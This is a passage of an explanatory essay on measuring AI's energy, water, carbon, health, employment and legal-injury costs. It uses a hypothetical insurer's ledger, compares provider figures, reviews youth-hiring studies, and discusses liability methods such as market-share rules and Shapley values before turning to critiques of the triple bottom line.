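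Luccioni and colleagues list published figures for training energy that range from 0.8 MWh for a tiny research model to 3,500 MWh for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 310,000 MWh, which would add 0.31 Wh to each request even if spread over a trillion requests. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) argues that they should publish the environmental impact of whole research projects, stage by stage.

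Dividing the footprint of training by the number of requests also gives a one-line question the same share as a long task that processes thousands of times more text. Dividing it by the number of tokens accounts for length but could give long tasks too large a share, because most of their tokens may be text that the model has already processed and can reuse with little computation.

Chip manufacture raises a similar problem, because one chip may be used for many models over its life. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, took apart an Nvidia A100, a chip that many companies used to train AI, and analysed the metals in its parts. They estimated 16 kinds of environmental damage from making, using and disposing of the chips that trained GPT-4. They relied on an unofficial estimate of 57 million chip-hours, which at 400 watts per chip comes to about 23 GWh, excluding the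 rest of the servers and the cooling.

Electricity for training caused 96% of the effect on the climate, but chip manufacturing caused 94% of the toxic harm to people and 81% of the nutrient pollution in fresh water. Much of the damage from manufacturing came from the copper in the heatsink, the metal block that draws heat from the chip. Measuring only carbon would therefore greatly understate the harm from manufacturing.

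Falk and colleagues divided each chip's lifetime burden by the hours it spent doing useful work. They assumed that chips last three years and never stand idle, so the training run's 57 million hours used up the equivalent of about 2,170 chips. If the chips had been idle half the time, the run would have used up twice as many.

The Green Software Foundation, an industry group that writes standards for measuring software's emissions, divides the burden by time reserved. Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) gives the formula:

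M = TE × (TiR ÷ EL) × (RR ÷ ToR)

TE is the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware, TiR the time a user reserves it, and EL its expected life. RR is the amount of hardware the user reserves and ToR the total available. If a server with eight chips caused 4,000 kg of emissions and should last four years, a company that reserves two of the chips for a month is responsible for 4,000 × (1 ÷ 48) × (2 ÷ 8), or about 21 kg. If the operator expects the server to last six years, the company's share falls to 14 kg. If nobody reserves the server for half its life, half of its manufacturing emissions are not assigned to any user. Falk and colleagues' method would instead divide them among the hours of use.

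### Why Google's and Mistral's figures differ

A month before Google, the French AI company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token response, roughly a page of text. Microsoft published newer figures in 2026. A dash in the table means the company did not state that item.

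| | Google | Mistral | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | 400-token response | Typical query |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | – | 0.16–0.60 Wh |
| Emissions | 0.03 g | 1.14 g | – |
| Water | 0.26 ml | 45 ml | 0–0.067 ml |
| Method | Metered in the company's data centres | Life-cycle assessment | Computer model |
| Emissions from electricity | Market-based | Location-based | – |
| Water counted | Cooling on site | Cooling and upstream uses, without a breakdown | Cooling on site |

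Accounting rules explain part of the difference in emissions. Google's electricity in 2024 caused 345 grams of emissions per kWh by location-based accounting, but only 94 by market-based accounting, which credits Google's clean power purchases. With the location-based figure, the median prompt would have caused about 0.09 grams, including 0.01 for hardware. That reduces the gap with Mistral from nearly 40-fold to about 12-fold. Model size may explain much of the rest. Mistral found that emissions and water use rise roughly in proportion to a model's size, and Google's median prompt may well have gone to a fairly small model.

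The gap in water use is even larger, more than 170-fold. Google counted only the water that evaporated while cooling its data centres, which it calculated by multiplying the energy that reached the computers by its average of 1.15 litres per kWh. Mistral included upstream effects such as the manufacture of servers.

Google's figure would still be far below Mistral's if it included the water used by power stations. At the Californian and Pacific Northwest rates used earlier for the 60 MW data centre, generating 0.24 Wh takes between 0.1 and 1.9 ml of water, which would bring Google's total to at most 2.2 ml. If Mistral's response took ten times as much energy, the total could reach about 22 ml, half of what Mistral reported. The remainder might come from chip factories, but nobody can check this without a breakdown of Mistral's figure.

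A town needs a figure like Google's, because water that evaporates at a distant power station does not come from the town's reservoir. Mistral's broader measure is more useful for judging a model's whole burden, but a single total does not show how much of the water came from dry places.

Mistral's totals for the whole model are also hard to interpret because they do not separate training from use. Mistral lists 20,400 tonnes of emissions and 281,000 cubic metres of water under training, but says that these totals describe the model "after 18 months of usage". If all the emissions came from training, spreading them over ten billion responses would add about 2 grams to each, more than generating the response itself causes.

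### Reasoning, video and agents

Estimates for short chatbot answers now agree fairly well. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of AI energy use and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. Five separate estimates for the usual models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and similar services fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Longer tasks take much more energy, and the estimates for them are much less certain:

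| Task | Central estimate (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |

Almost all the estimates are incomplete. Of the 132 that give an energy value, only one fully counts idle machines, and none gives a per-task figure that includes hardware manufacturing. The video figures come from models that anyone can download, because no provider has published measurements for its leading video system.

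A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and generating this text uses most of the extra energy. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues), the study behind Microsoft's figures, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for an ordinary query. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* reports that the study's estimate rises to 3.91 Wh when the typical answer grows from 300 tokens to 5,000. The higher figure is close to Bahi's central estimate, which rests largely on a different modelling study.

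Luo and colleagues measured far more energy per problem. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized Chinese model, problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. The model used an average of 87 Wh per problem with its reasoning mode on and about 50 Wh with it off. But the server worked on only one problem at a time. If it had used as little energy per token as it did when handling many requests at once, the 87 Wh would have fallen to about 2.7 Wh. A commercial service probably could not save quite that much, because long answers take up memory and reduce the number of requests a server can handle at once.

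The same researchers measured a coding agent, which alternates between calling the model and running commands. On 50 tasks fixing real software, it used an average of 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh, per task. That is about 35 minutes of work at the server's average power. The chips were nearly idle while the agent ran commands and tests, and each step tended to take longer as the agent accumulated more text to process. A commercial provider could fill the idle time with other customers' requests, but it might also use a larger model. The 830 Wh covers the whole server but not cooling for the building.

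The lower figure of 150 Wh comes from the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who analysed eight weeks of his personal use of Anthropic's Claude Code. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* reports that 1,138 prompts led to over 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. The software logged the tokens exactly, but Hausfather had to assume how much energy each one took. About 96% of the tokens were text the agent had already processed and was rereading. Hausfather assumed that rereading a token takes 10% of the energy of processing a new one, mainly because Anthropic charges 10% of the price. Varying that assumption from 1% to 25% accounts for much of the range from 60 to 290 Wh.

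### Which power stations to count

After estimating a model's electricity use, an accountant must decide which power stations' emissions to count. Location-based accounting, which uses the average emissions of the local grid, is suited to comparing places. The Green Software Foundation puts that average at about 20 grams per kWh in Sweden and 700 in Poland, so moving a model between the two could change its emissions 35-fold even if it used the same amount of electricity.

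Market-based accounting gives a company credit for buying clean power, which is useful if the purchase leads someone to build a wind farm. It can also make the technology appear to improve faster than it did. Google reported that emissions from a median prompt fell 44-fold in the year to May 2025, while energy use fell 33-fold. Most of the extra fall came from a drop in Google's market-based emissions figure from 135 to 94 grams per kWh. Its location-based figure fell only from 366 to 345.

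Both methods normally use average emissions, which work well for dividing up responsibility because everyone's shares add up to the grid's total. They are less suitable for predicting how a new data centre will change emissions. Suppose a grid gets 80% of its power from nuclear and hydropower stations and 20% from coal plants that emit 900 grams per kWh. Its average is 180 grams per kWh. But if the nuclear and hydropower stations already run at full output, coal plants will supply the extra electricity for a new data centre, and its marginal emissions will be 900 grams per kWh. On a grid with wind farms, marginal emissions could be close to zero on a windy night when some turbines would otherwise be switched off.

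Marginal emissions are the better guide when an operator chooses where to build or when to run a flexible job. But they are harder to verify, because nobody can observe what the grid would have done without the data centre, and they change over the years as new demand leads companies to build power stations. An account of last year's use should therefore start with location-based averages, and a provider could show its clean power purchases on a separate line.

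The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose standards most companies use to report emissions, is revising its guidance on purchased energy, and its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) sets out the responses to its proposals. According to the FRC, the British accounting regulator, the draft keeps both accounting methods but tightens the market-based one. OneStop ESG explains that companies can now use a certificate for solar power generated in June to cover electricity they used in December. Under the proposal, the certificate would generally have to be for power generated in the same hour the company used the electricity, by a generator whose power could plausibly reach it.

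Hourly matching could make a large difference to a data centre that runs day and night. A centre that uses 100 MWh every hour needs 2,400 MWh a day. A solar farm that produces 300 MWh an hour for eight hours generates the same amount, so under the present rules an operator that buys the farm's certificates can report zero emissions from its electricity. With hourly matching, the certificates would cover only the 800 MWh the centre used while the sun was shining, and the operator would have to account for the other 1,600 MWh.

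GHG Protocol (2026) is also developing separate requirements for reporting the effects of projects and power purchases. These could help a company show that its contract led to a new wind farm without subtracting the benefit from its own emissions. Nellissery and Todea (2026), in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, do not expect the next consultation before the second quarter of 2027. They also report almost universal support for protecting existing power contracts from the new rules.

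### Proposed standards for AI

Even with settled rules for electricity, providers would still need a common way to measure AI. The Green Software Foundation proposes to add the emissions from electricity to a share of the emissions from hardware, then divide by a unit of work:

SCI = (E × I + M) ÷ R

E is the electricity, I the local emissions per kWh, M the share of hardware emissions from the earlier formula, and R the unit, which would be a token for a language model, a second for video and a completed task for an agent. The standard does not let companies subtract carbon offsets. It puts training in a separate score for the provider, which avoids guessing how many requests a model will answer but leaves training out of the customer's score.

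Watershed, which sells carbon accounting software, includes training in its method, according to the Embedding Project's *Estimating GHG emissions from AI use*. It reports emissions per million tokens, a convenient unit for companies that already pay by the token. But token counts can be a misleading guide to the energy agents use. In a comparison of coding agents in *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026), the agent that processed the fewest tokens used the most energy. Measuring energy per completed task, the Green Software Foundation's unit, would have shown that agent's higher energy use.

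Google and Mistral both want a common standard, but Mistral wants it to use location-based emissions, while Google's study uses market-based ones. The European Commission is also working on a measurement framework. Whichever method is adopted, somebody independent will have to check the figures. The Green Software Foundation admits that companies report their own scores and that its standard does not require verification.

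### The insurer's energy, water and carbon

These measurements can be used for a first estimate of the environmental lines in the insurer's ledger. If each of its 10 million requests a year used as much energy as Google's median prompt, 0.24 Wh, the total would be 2.4 MWh a year. The table compares this with 10 million agent tasks, using both Hausfather's estimate and Luo and colleagues' measurement. It uses Google's average emissions and cooling water for 2024, and adds Google's 9% for overheads to Luo and colleagues' figure. An insurer's AI agent would do different work from a coding agent, so the columns for agent tasks give only a rough idea of scale.

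| Yearly total for 10 million requests | Short prompts, 0.24 Wh | Agent tasks, 150 Wh (estimated) | Agent tasks, 830 Wh (metered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, including overheads | 2.4 MWh | 1,500 MWh | 9,050 MWh |
| Cooling water | 2,600 litres | 1.6 million litres | 9.5 million litres |
| Water at power stations | 1,200–19,000 litres | 0.7–12 million litres | 4–72 million litres |
| Emissions from electricity, location-based | 0.8 tonnes | 520 tonnes | 3,100 tonnes |
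| Emissions from electricity, market-based | 0.2 tonnes | 140 tonnes | 850 tonnes |

For short prompts, the insurer could reasonably rely on an estimate. Making the chips would add about 0.1 tonnes of emissions at Google's rate. The insurer's share of 50 GWh of training would add 0.5 MWh if the model answered a trillion requests, or 5 MWh if it answered 100 billion, so that share could exceed the electricity used by all the insurer's requests. With Mistral's figures instead of Google's, the insurer would report 11.4 tonnes of emissions and 450,000 litres of water. Both are much higher, but still small for a company with 200 claims staff.

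The insurer is unlikely to give all 10 million requests to agents, because the electricity in the last column would cost about $900,000 at 10 cents per kWh, over four times what the insurer now pays for the model. Agents might more plausibly handle 1% of the requests, perhaps to investigate complicated claims. Those 100,000 tasks would use about 90 MWh by the metered figure, or 38 times as much electricity as the other 99% of requests combined. They would use 15 MWh by Hausfather's estimate, or six times as much as the other requests.

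If the insurer's contract requires its provider to report energy per thousand requests, the insurer should ask for separate figures for short questions and agent tasks. A single average would rise sharply when agents took on more of the work, and the insurer could not tell whether the agents or a less efficient model had caused the increase.

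## Tracing social harm to a single AI system

The insurer can estimate its model's electricity use from a measured figure and a count of requests. Its social costs are harder to estimate because no meter records illness or lost jobs. How far anyone can trace a social cost to one AI system depends on the kind of cost. Air pollution leaves a physical trail from the exhaust pipe to the people who breathe it. Job losses show up only when economists compare groups of workers, while an injury to a particular person often leaves a written record.

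### From exhaust to illness

Data centres pollute the air through their own generators and the power stations that supply them. Both can release nitrogen oxides, sulphur dioxide and fine particles, which contribute to asthma, heart disease and early death. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first released as *The Unpaid Toll*, gives the best-known estimate of the damage in the United States.

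Han and colleagues divided the country into 14 grid regions and calculated the share of each region's electricity that went to data centres. They assigned data centres the same share of the pollution from the region's power stations. For backup generators, they assumed emissions at 10% of the level that permits allow. They entered these emissions into COBRA, the EPA's screening model, which estimates how pollution spreads between counties, how many more people fall ill or die as a result, and what that costs.

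The estimate for 2023 is about 430 deaths and a cost of $6.7 billion (range $5.0 billion to $8.3 billion), or $47 per household. If data centres grow quickly, the cost in 2028 would be about $21 billion, with 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. With slower growth, it would be $11.7 billion. The 2023 cost is only 1.3% of the damage from all fuel burned in American power stations, industry and buildings, but very unevenly spread. Households in the worst-affected county bear about seven times the national average. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

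In COBRA, damage rises roughly in line with emissions, so a model's share of the electricity gives a fair first estimate of its share of the harm. Dividing the $6.7 billion by the 176 TWh that data centres used gives 3.8 cents per kWh. At that rate, the insurer's 10 million short prompts, which use 2.4 MWh a year, would cause about $90 of health damage, and 10 million agent tasks would cause about $340,000 at the higher, metered energy figure. These estimates use national averages, and a request that runs on coal power upwind of a city does far more harm than one that runs on hydropower.

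Han and colleagues deliberately ignored companies' contracts to buy wind power, because the harm depends on where the pollution falls, and a wind farm in Texas does not clean the air in West Virginia. Companies with such contracts might object to this. The assumption about generators also looks slightly high, since Virginia's data centres emitted about 7% of their permitted amounts in 2023. Using 7% would lower the national total by only about 2%, because power stations cause most of the damage.

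The 2028 figures deserve more caution because COBRA's forecast of background pollution reflects the regulations in force in May 2018. Han and colleagues warn that later changes could make it substantially wrong. Their method also shares out existing pollution, so it does not show how much cleaner the air would be without data centres. They describe the results as a first approximation and say nobody should use them to judge a specific site.

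In a later study, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide around the gas turbines that power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre from Southaven, Mississippi, near the Tennessee border. For each hourly scan from one satellite, the researchers took the reading within 5 km of the turbines and subtracted the reading for similar land 10 to 20 km away. They then compared the result with those for the same hours and days in 2024 and 2025.

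From April to July 2026, local excess pollution rose by about half the site's earlier pollution level. This was the most unusual increase at any of 656 American urban locations since 2020. The excess grew as the operator added turbines, and it extended downwind. Two nearby power stations could not have caused it unless they had emitted about 75 times as much as they did. This is strong evidence that the excess came from the turbines.

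Qiang and colleagues then estimated the turbines' emissions from engineering data and used an air quality model to estimate the resulting deaths. They arrived at about 4.4 deaths a year, 82% of them outside Mississippi, the state that authorised the turbines. Using a more recent study of how pollution affects mortality would raise the figure to 8.5. Both figures leave out ozone, asthma caused by nitrogen dioxide, and particles that the turbines emit directly.

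The evidence that the turbines polluted the air is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the pollution caused any particular death. Nobody could name the four people, because their deaths look like other deaths from heart or lung disease. Satellite data also can't show how much of the pollution came from each model that ran in the building. But an accountant could divide the damage among those models by their electricity use, and a regulator can require cleaner turbines without knowing who died. Turbines without catalytic filters produced 78% of the electricity and 98% of the nitrogen oxides. Over 30 years, filters on new turbines would prevent damage worth about one and a half times what the filters cost, provided the regulator counts damage in every state.

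Such turbines may soon matter more to national estimates. Han and colleagues left on-site gas plants out of their estimates because these plants are still uncommon, but Qiang and colleagues cite 189 gigawatts in development to supply American data centres directly.

### Comparing exposed and less exposed workers

When a young translator cannot find a job, there are no emissions to trace back to a particular AI system. Economists instead rate occupations by how much of their work AI could do, then check whether employment has lagged more in the more exposed occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes this as the approach of several prominent studies.

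Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, applied it to payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the difference came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from people leaving their jobs.

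Higher interest rates are another possible explanation for the gap. The Federal Reserve began to raise rates in March 2022, and costly borrowing could have led technology firms, which employ many people in jobs exposed to AI, to stop hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they allowed for each occupation's exposure to interest rates and when they left out technology firms. They also found that it kept widening long after rates had peaked. Interest rates are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they could explain part of it.

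The same study also found that the employment paths of exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for workers' education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

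French data show a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, combines administrative records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' use of AI. In its results, as reported in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds by March 2026 were 28% below their November 2022 level in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% below it in the least exposed.

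Departures fell too, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Firms that reported heavy use of AI did not differ significantly from others in their total number of employees. Some firms needed fewer recruits because fewer people left, so the 28% fall in hiring is a poor measure of jobs lost. The fall still hurts people looking for a first permanent job.

Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The agency used labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily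 replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group.

Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Canadian study, pointed to American tariffs and sharp changes in immigration as competing causes. Mehdi also noted that hiring in coding jobs had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so the later fall to 1.9% may partly reflect firms correcting for overhiring. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have struggled more to find work in highly exposed occupations since 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) linked the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy, although younger applicants fared worse than older ones in AI-related fields.

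Economists could also extend the pre-pandemic trend in white-collar employment and count the jobs missing relative to it. But the estimate would depend entirely on assuming that the trend would have continued without AI. Higher interest rates, or a correction after the pandemic hiring boom, would also leave employment below the trend.

Together, the studies make it plausible that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some exposed jobs, at least in the United States and France. None can show how many jobs were lost because of a particular model. Exposure scores describe occupations, so a claims handler gets the same score whether the employer uses Anthropic's model, OpenAI's or none. The French comparison of heavy AI users with other firms comes closer to measuring the effect of adoption, but it groups users of all models together. Comparing hiring trends with release dates doesn't help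 much either, because competing providers often release similar models within months of each other.

Employers' own explanations for redundancies do not reliably show whether AI caused them. DG Trésor, the French finance ministry's economics department, notes that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons.

A large employer could get a better answer by giving a model to a randomly chosen half of its offices and comparing staffing in the two halves a year later. Interest rates would affect both halves alike, so they could not explain a difference. Giving the other half a rival provider's model would let the employer compare the two models. The experiment would cover only the employer's own offices, so it would miss the jobs that competitors cut in response.

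### Injury to one person

Lawyers can trace an individual injury to a system much more directly. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in a California court in August 2025. The evidence included months of his conversations with ChatGPT, so nobody had to estimate which company's chatbot he had used. The parents alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

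The same records did not settle causation. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, saying that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years before using it. A chat log can show what a system wrote and when, but not what the user would have done if the system had written something else.

In an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a court dealt with this question before trial. A 14-year-old in Florida had died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app, and his mother sued the app's developer and Google. In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the mother needed only a plausible account of how the app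 had led to the death.

At trial she would have had to prove that the chatbot caused the death. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which broke the chain of causation, though many now make exceptions where the defendant could have foreseen it. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never ruled on causation.

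Conway also let claims against Google proceed, on allegations that it had helped to build its technology into the app. A supplier can therefore face a trial even if it never dealt with the user, although the settlement left open how much of the harm, if any, Google was responsible for.

The insurer can also trace a refused claim to its model more easily than it can trace a single lost job, as long as it keeps the model's drafts. If the model drafts a refusal that deprives a customer of $20,000, the file should contain the claim, the draft and the name of the employee who approved it. A reviewer can then check whether the decision was wrong and whether the employee changed the draft.

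### When a rival system would have done the same

The "but for" test gives strange results when several systems are equally dangerous. Suppose chatbots A and B would both give a user the same harmful medical advice. The user asks A, follows the advice and falls ill. Without A, the user would have asked B and fallen ill anyway, so A is not a "but for" cause of the illness. The same reasoning would have cleared B if the user had asked B instead. Each company could escape responsibility by arguing that the other's chatbot would have caused the same harm, even though the user would have stayed well if both chatbots had been safe.

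Courts have ways to handle this. If two people set fires that merge and destroy a house that either fire would have burned down alone, a court can hold both people responsible. If only one fire reached the house, the person who set it usually cannot escape responsibility by arguing that another would have arrived later. By the same logic, A should be held responsible because it gave the advice, and B should not because it injured nobody. But this works only if someone knows which system the user asked.

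The Supreme Court of California dealt with a similar lack of information in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed tumours she attributed to DES, a drug doctors had prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later she could not tell which had made the pills her mother took. The court held that she could sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

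Market-share liability charges each company for its share of a risk that the companies created together, without requiring proof of which one harmed a particular person. For example, a recruitment service might send each job application to one of three providers' models and keep no record of which. If an applicant wins $100,000 for a discriminatory rejection, and the models handle 50%, 30% and 20% of applications, their providers pay $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000. Over many such cases, each provider pays for roughly the harm it caused, provided the models discriminate equally often.

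That condition will often fail, because AI models differ much more than pills made to the same formula. Suppose two models each handle half the applications, and one wrongly rejects 1% of applicants while the other wrongly rejects 3%. The better model causes a quarter of the wrongful rejections, but its provider pays half the damages. The worse model's provider also has less reason to improve it, since its rival pays for part of the harm its model causes. American courts have mostly refused to extend the *Sindell* rule to products such as asbestos, whose danger varies from one product to another.

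AI allows a simpler remedy, because software can record, at almost no cost, which model handled each request. A legal duty to keep that record would make market-share liability unnecessary in most cases of individual injury. It would do little for people who breathe a region's power station exhaust, because many companies contribute to that harm.

### Dividing one harm between several companies

Even when the AI system involved is known, the harm may have required the actions of several companies. Suppose a faulty model leads the insurer to refuse valid claims, and customers lose 90 in total. The harm would not have happened if the provider had supplied a sound model, or if the insurer had checked the model before using it. Under the "but for" test, each company is therefore a cause of the whole 90. That may be enough to establish liability, but a ledger that charged 90 to each would record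 180 of harm, twice what the customers lost.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides such a total so that the shares add up. It imagines the companies joining one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much harm each one adds when it joins. A company's share is the average of what it adds:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

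Here φᵢ is company i's share, n is the number of companies, S is a group that does not include i, and v(S) is the harm that group S would cause by itself. The sum runs over all such groups.

The cloud host that ran the model is the third company in the example. It is replaceable, because the provider could have rented the same computers elsewhere, so the provider and the insurer would cause the full 90 with or without it. No other group that lacks either of them causes any harm. With three companies there are six possible orders:

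| Order of joining | Provider adds | Insurer adds | Cloud host adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, insurer, host | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Provider, host, insurer | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Insurer, provider, host | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurer, host, provider | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Host, provider, insurer | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Host, insurer, provider | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 45 | 0 |

The provider and the insurer each owe 45, and the host owes nothing. If no other host could have run the model, all three companies would have been necessary and each would owe 30.

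The answer therefore depends heavily on which companies count as replaceable. If a rival provider's model had the same fault and the insurer could easily have bought it, the actual provider would be as replaceable as the host. Its share would fall to zero and the insurer would owe all 90. If the rival were added to the calculation as a separate company, the insurer would owe 60 and each provider 15, even though the rival sold the insurer nothing. It seems better to include only the companies that took part, and to treat one as replaceable only if its substitute would have done nothing wrong. Most cloud hosts would then count as replaceable, but a provider could not avoid its share by pointing to an equally faulty rival.

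The Shapley value also does not reflect blame. If the provider had warned the insurer never to let the model refuse claims without a human check, many people would want the insurer to pay more than 45. Courts commonly divide damages by comparing how badly each party behaved, which is less precise but lets them consider such a warning. The Shapley value is more useful for accounts, where the aim is to avoid counting the same harm twice.

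### Filling in the jobs line

The insurer can now try to fill in the lost-jobs line of its ledger. Suppose it starts with 200 claims staff and cuts 40 posts in the two years after it adopts the model. Similar insurers of the same size that did not adopt AI cut 25 on average over the same period, perhaps because customers made fewer claims or higher interest rates led managers to save money. The insurer's best estimate is that 40 − 25 = 15 of the posts were lost because it adopted AI.

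The estimate of 15 could be too high or too low. Insurers that buy AI may be the ones whose managers already wanted to cut staff, in which case some of the 15 posts would have gone anyway. But the insurer may also have used its lower costs to win customers from competitors, who then cut staff themselves. Some of their 25 lost posts would then be due to AI, and 15 would be too low. It would help to check whether the two groups of insurers cut staff at the same rate before any of them used AI. If individual insurers without AI cut anywhere from 10 to 40 posts, this insurer's 40 could also be ordinary variation.

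Tracing the 15 lost posts to this particular model requires another comparison, with similar insurers that adopted a rival's model. If those insurers also cut 40 posts on average, the effect of choosing this model is zero. The 15 posts were then lost to the use of AI in general, and an insurer that switched provider would not save any of them. If the other insurers cut 37, about three of the lost posts would trace to the choice of this model.

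The insurer should also count posts that it left empty, since the American and French studies found that the change came mainly through hiring. Nobody can identify the people it would otherwise have hired, so they cannot be compensated individually. A tax that funds help for displaced workers in general would not require identifying them. Putting a price on the 15 posts is a separate problem.

The ledger entry might read: "40 posts cut or left empty; about 15 of these due to adopting AI, based on a comparison with similar insurers; no measurable effect from the choice of model." The insurer should enter all 15 in its own accounts even if the provider's effect is zero, because its managers chose to use the time the model saved to reduce staff.

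## Whether social, environmental and financial results can be added up

If the insurer reports 15 lost jobs and about a tonne of carbon dioxide, readers still can't tell whether its model did more good than harm. They would need to express the jobs, the carbon and the profit in the same unit. Elkington wanted three separate accounts, so he did not ask for this. But even a separate account for people can have a bottom line only if someone can add lost jobs to wrongly refused claims, and the best-known critics of the triple bottom line think nobody can.

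### Norman and MacDonald's argument

In *Getting to the Bottom of “Triple Bottom Line”*, the philosophers Wayne Norman and Chris MacDonald (2004) asked which of the idea's claims were new. Supporters said that companies could measure their social performance, should improve it and report on it, and would profit from doing so in the long run. Many executives already agreed. The only new claim was that a company could combine its social results into one net figure, as it combines income and expenses into net profit.

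A company can calculate its profit by subtracting expenses from income because it records both in the same currency. Social results have no common unit. Norman and MacDonald imagined a firm where 20% of directors are women, 7% of senior managers belong to visible minorities, and the authorities have issued two fines for toxic emissions. Adding the percentages would be meaningless, and nobody can say how many female directors would offset a fine. The phrase "bottom line" therefore implies a figure that no company can calculate. Norman and MacDonald were surprised that no supporter of the triple bottom line had even sketched a formula for it.

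Someone could invent a points system, but the points would depend on its designer's values. If a firm gives 2% of its gross profits to charity and a court convicts it of price-fixing, reasonable people will disagree about whether it did more good than harm. Norman and MacDonald argued that people would never agree on a common scale as widely as they agree on accounting rules, though they did not try to prove that such a scale is impossible in principle. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on total well-being, believe in a common unit, but two of them could still disagree about how much well-being the price-fixing destroyed.

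Norman and MacDonald also thought that some duties should not be added up. A company that makes and keeps ten promises is no more ethical than one that makes and keeps a single promise. For the same reason, an insurer that refuses a valid claim cannot make up for it by planting trees.

Norman and MacDonald worried that in practice the phrase "triple bottom line" could shield companies that perform badly. A company can choose which figures to publish and switch to others the next year. Nobody can show that its social bottom line has fallen, because it never calculated one. Norman and MacDonald accepted that many companies had honest reasons for publishing triple bottom line reports, but thought that a principle this vague was most useful to hypocrites.

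The argument works better for social results than for environmental ones. Norman and MacDonald said that similar reasoning would rule out an environmental bottom line, but they did not explain how. Some environmental results can be added together, such as the tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted by a data centre and a chip factory. Adding carbon emissions to water use raises the same difficulty as adding up social results.

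### Pava's defence

Moses Pava, a professor of business ethics, accepted that the triple bottom line had limitations but called the critique "deeply flawed" in *A Response to “Getting to the Bottom of ‘Triple Bottom Line’”* (Pava, 2007). He pointed out that people also use several measures to judge a company's finances. The two critics replied in *Rescuing the Baby From the Triple-Bottom-Line* (MacDonald and Norman, 2007) that a handful of standard financial methods is nothing like the mass of measures and units used to judge a company's ethics.

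Pava was right that profit alone is a poor guide to a company's health, because a profitable firm can still run out of cash. But profit, debt and cash are all amounts of money, so an investor can compare a company's debts with its yearly profit. Nobody can compare staff turnover with litres of water in that way. Pava's point is a good reason to publish several social measures, but it does not show that those measures can be added up to a bottom line.

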